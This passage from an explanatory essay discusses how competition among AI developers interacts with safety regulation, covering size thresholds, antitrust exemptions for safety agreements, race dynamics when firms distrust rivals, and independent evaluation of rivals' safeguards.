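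A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, so the rule's design matters more than the company's motive. A threshold can spare small companies, as California's $500 million one does. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter duties on companies that are not building the most advanced models. A limit on the most capable models also restrains the leaders first, which helps their challengers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down gives up its advantage because the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. Costly licences for newcomers would instead protect the leaders.

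Some of these remedies could leave fewer companies in the market, which has its own dangers. If only one developer remained, customers couldn't punish it by leaving, outside testers would have no rival models to compare with its own, and one flaw could affect everyone who relied on its models. Tsoy's results also suggest that with fewer rivals, companies would compete less to prevent the everyday failures that customers notice. An antitrust exemption for safety talks could weaken competition further if companies also began to use the talks to fix prices. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by allowing only written, time-limited agreements on named safety measures, made with a regulator present.

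### Developers that trust only themselves

In a letter of December 2026, Zarkesh raises the concern that a company which trusts only itself may feed the race. A developer that believes its rivals are reckless has a reason to stay ahead of them, and to do so it may accept risks that it would reject if it thought they were careful. If each company thinks the same of the others, all of them will hurry for the sake of safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams also take more risks the worse they think a rival's win would be.

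Companies in this position can reply that they may be right about their rivals. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, and that a careful company with successful products can show others that care and profit are compatible. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguards also gives its competitors some influence over it. But a company is a poor judge of how careful it is, and every developer can claim to be careful.

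Outside inspection lets companies test claims about how careful their rivals are. If evaluators found that a rival's safeguards were as good as a company's own, the company would have less reason to rush to beat it. If they found that the rival was careless, the company would at least have evidence to take to a regulator. This works only if each company trusts the evaluators who inspect its rivals, so how they are chosen and paid matters as much to competitors as to customers.
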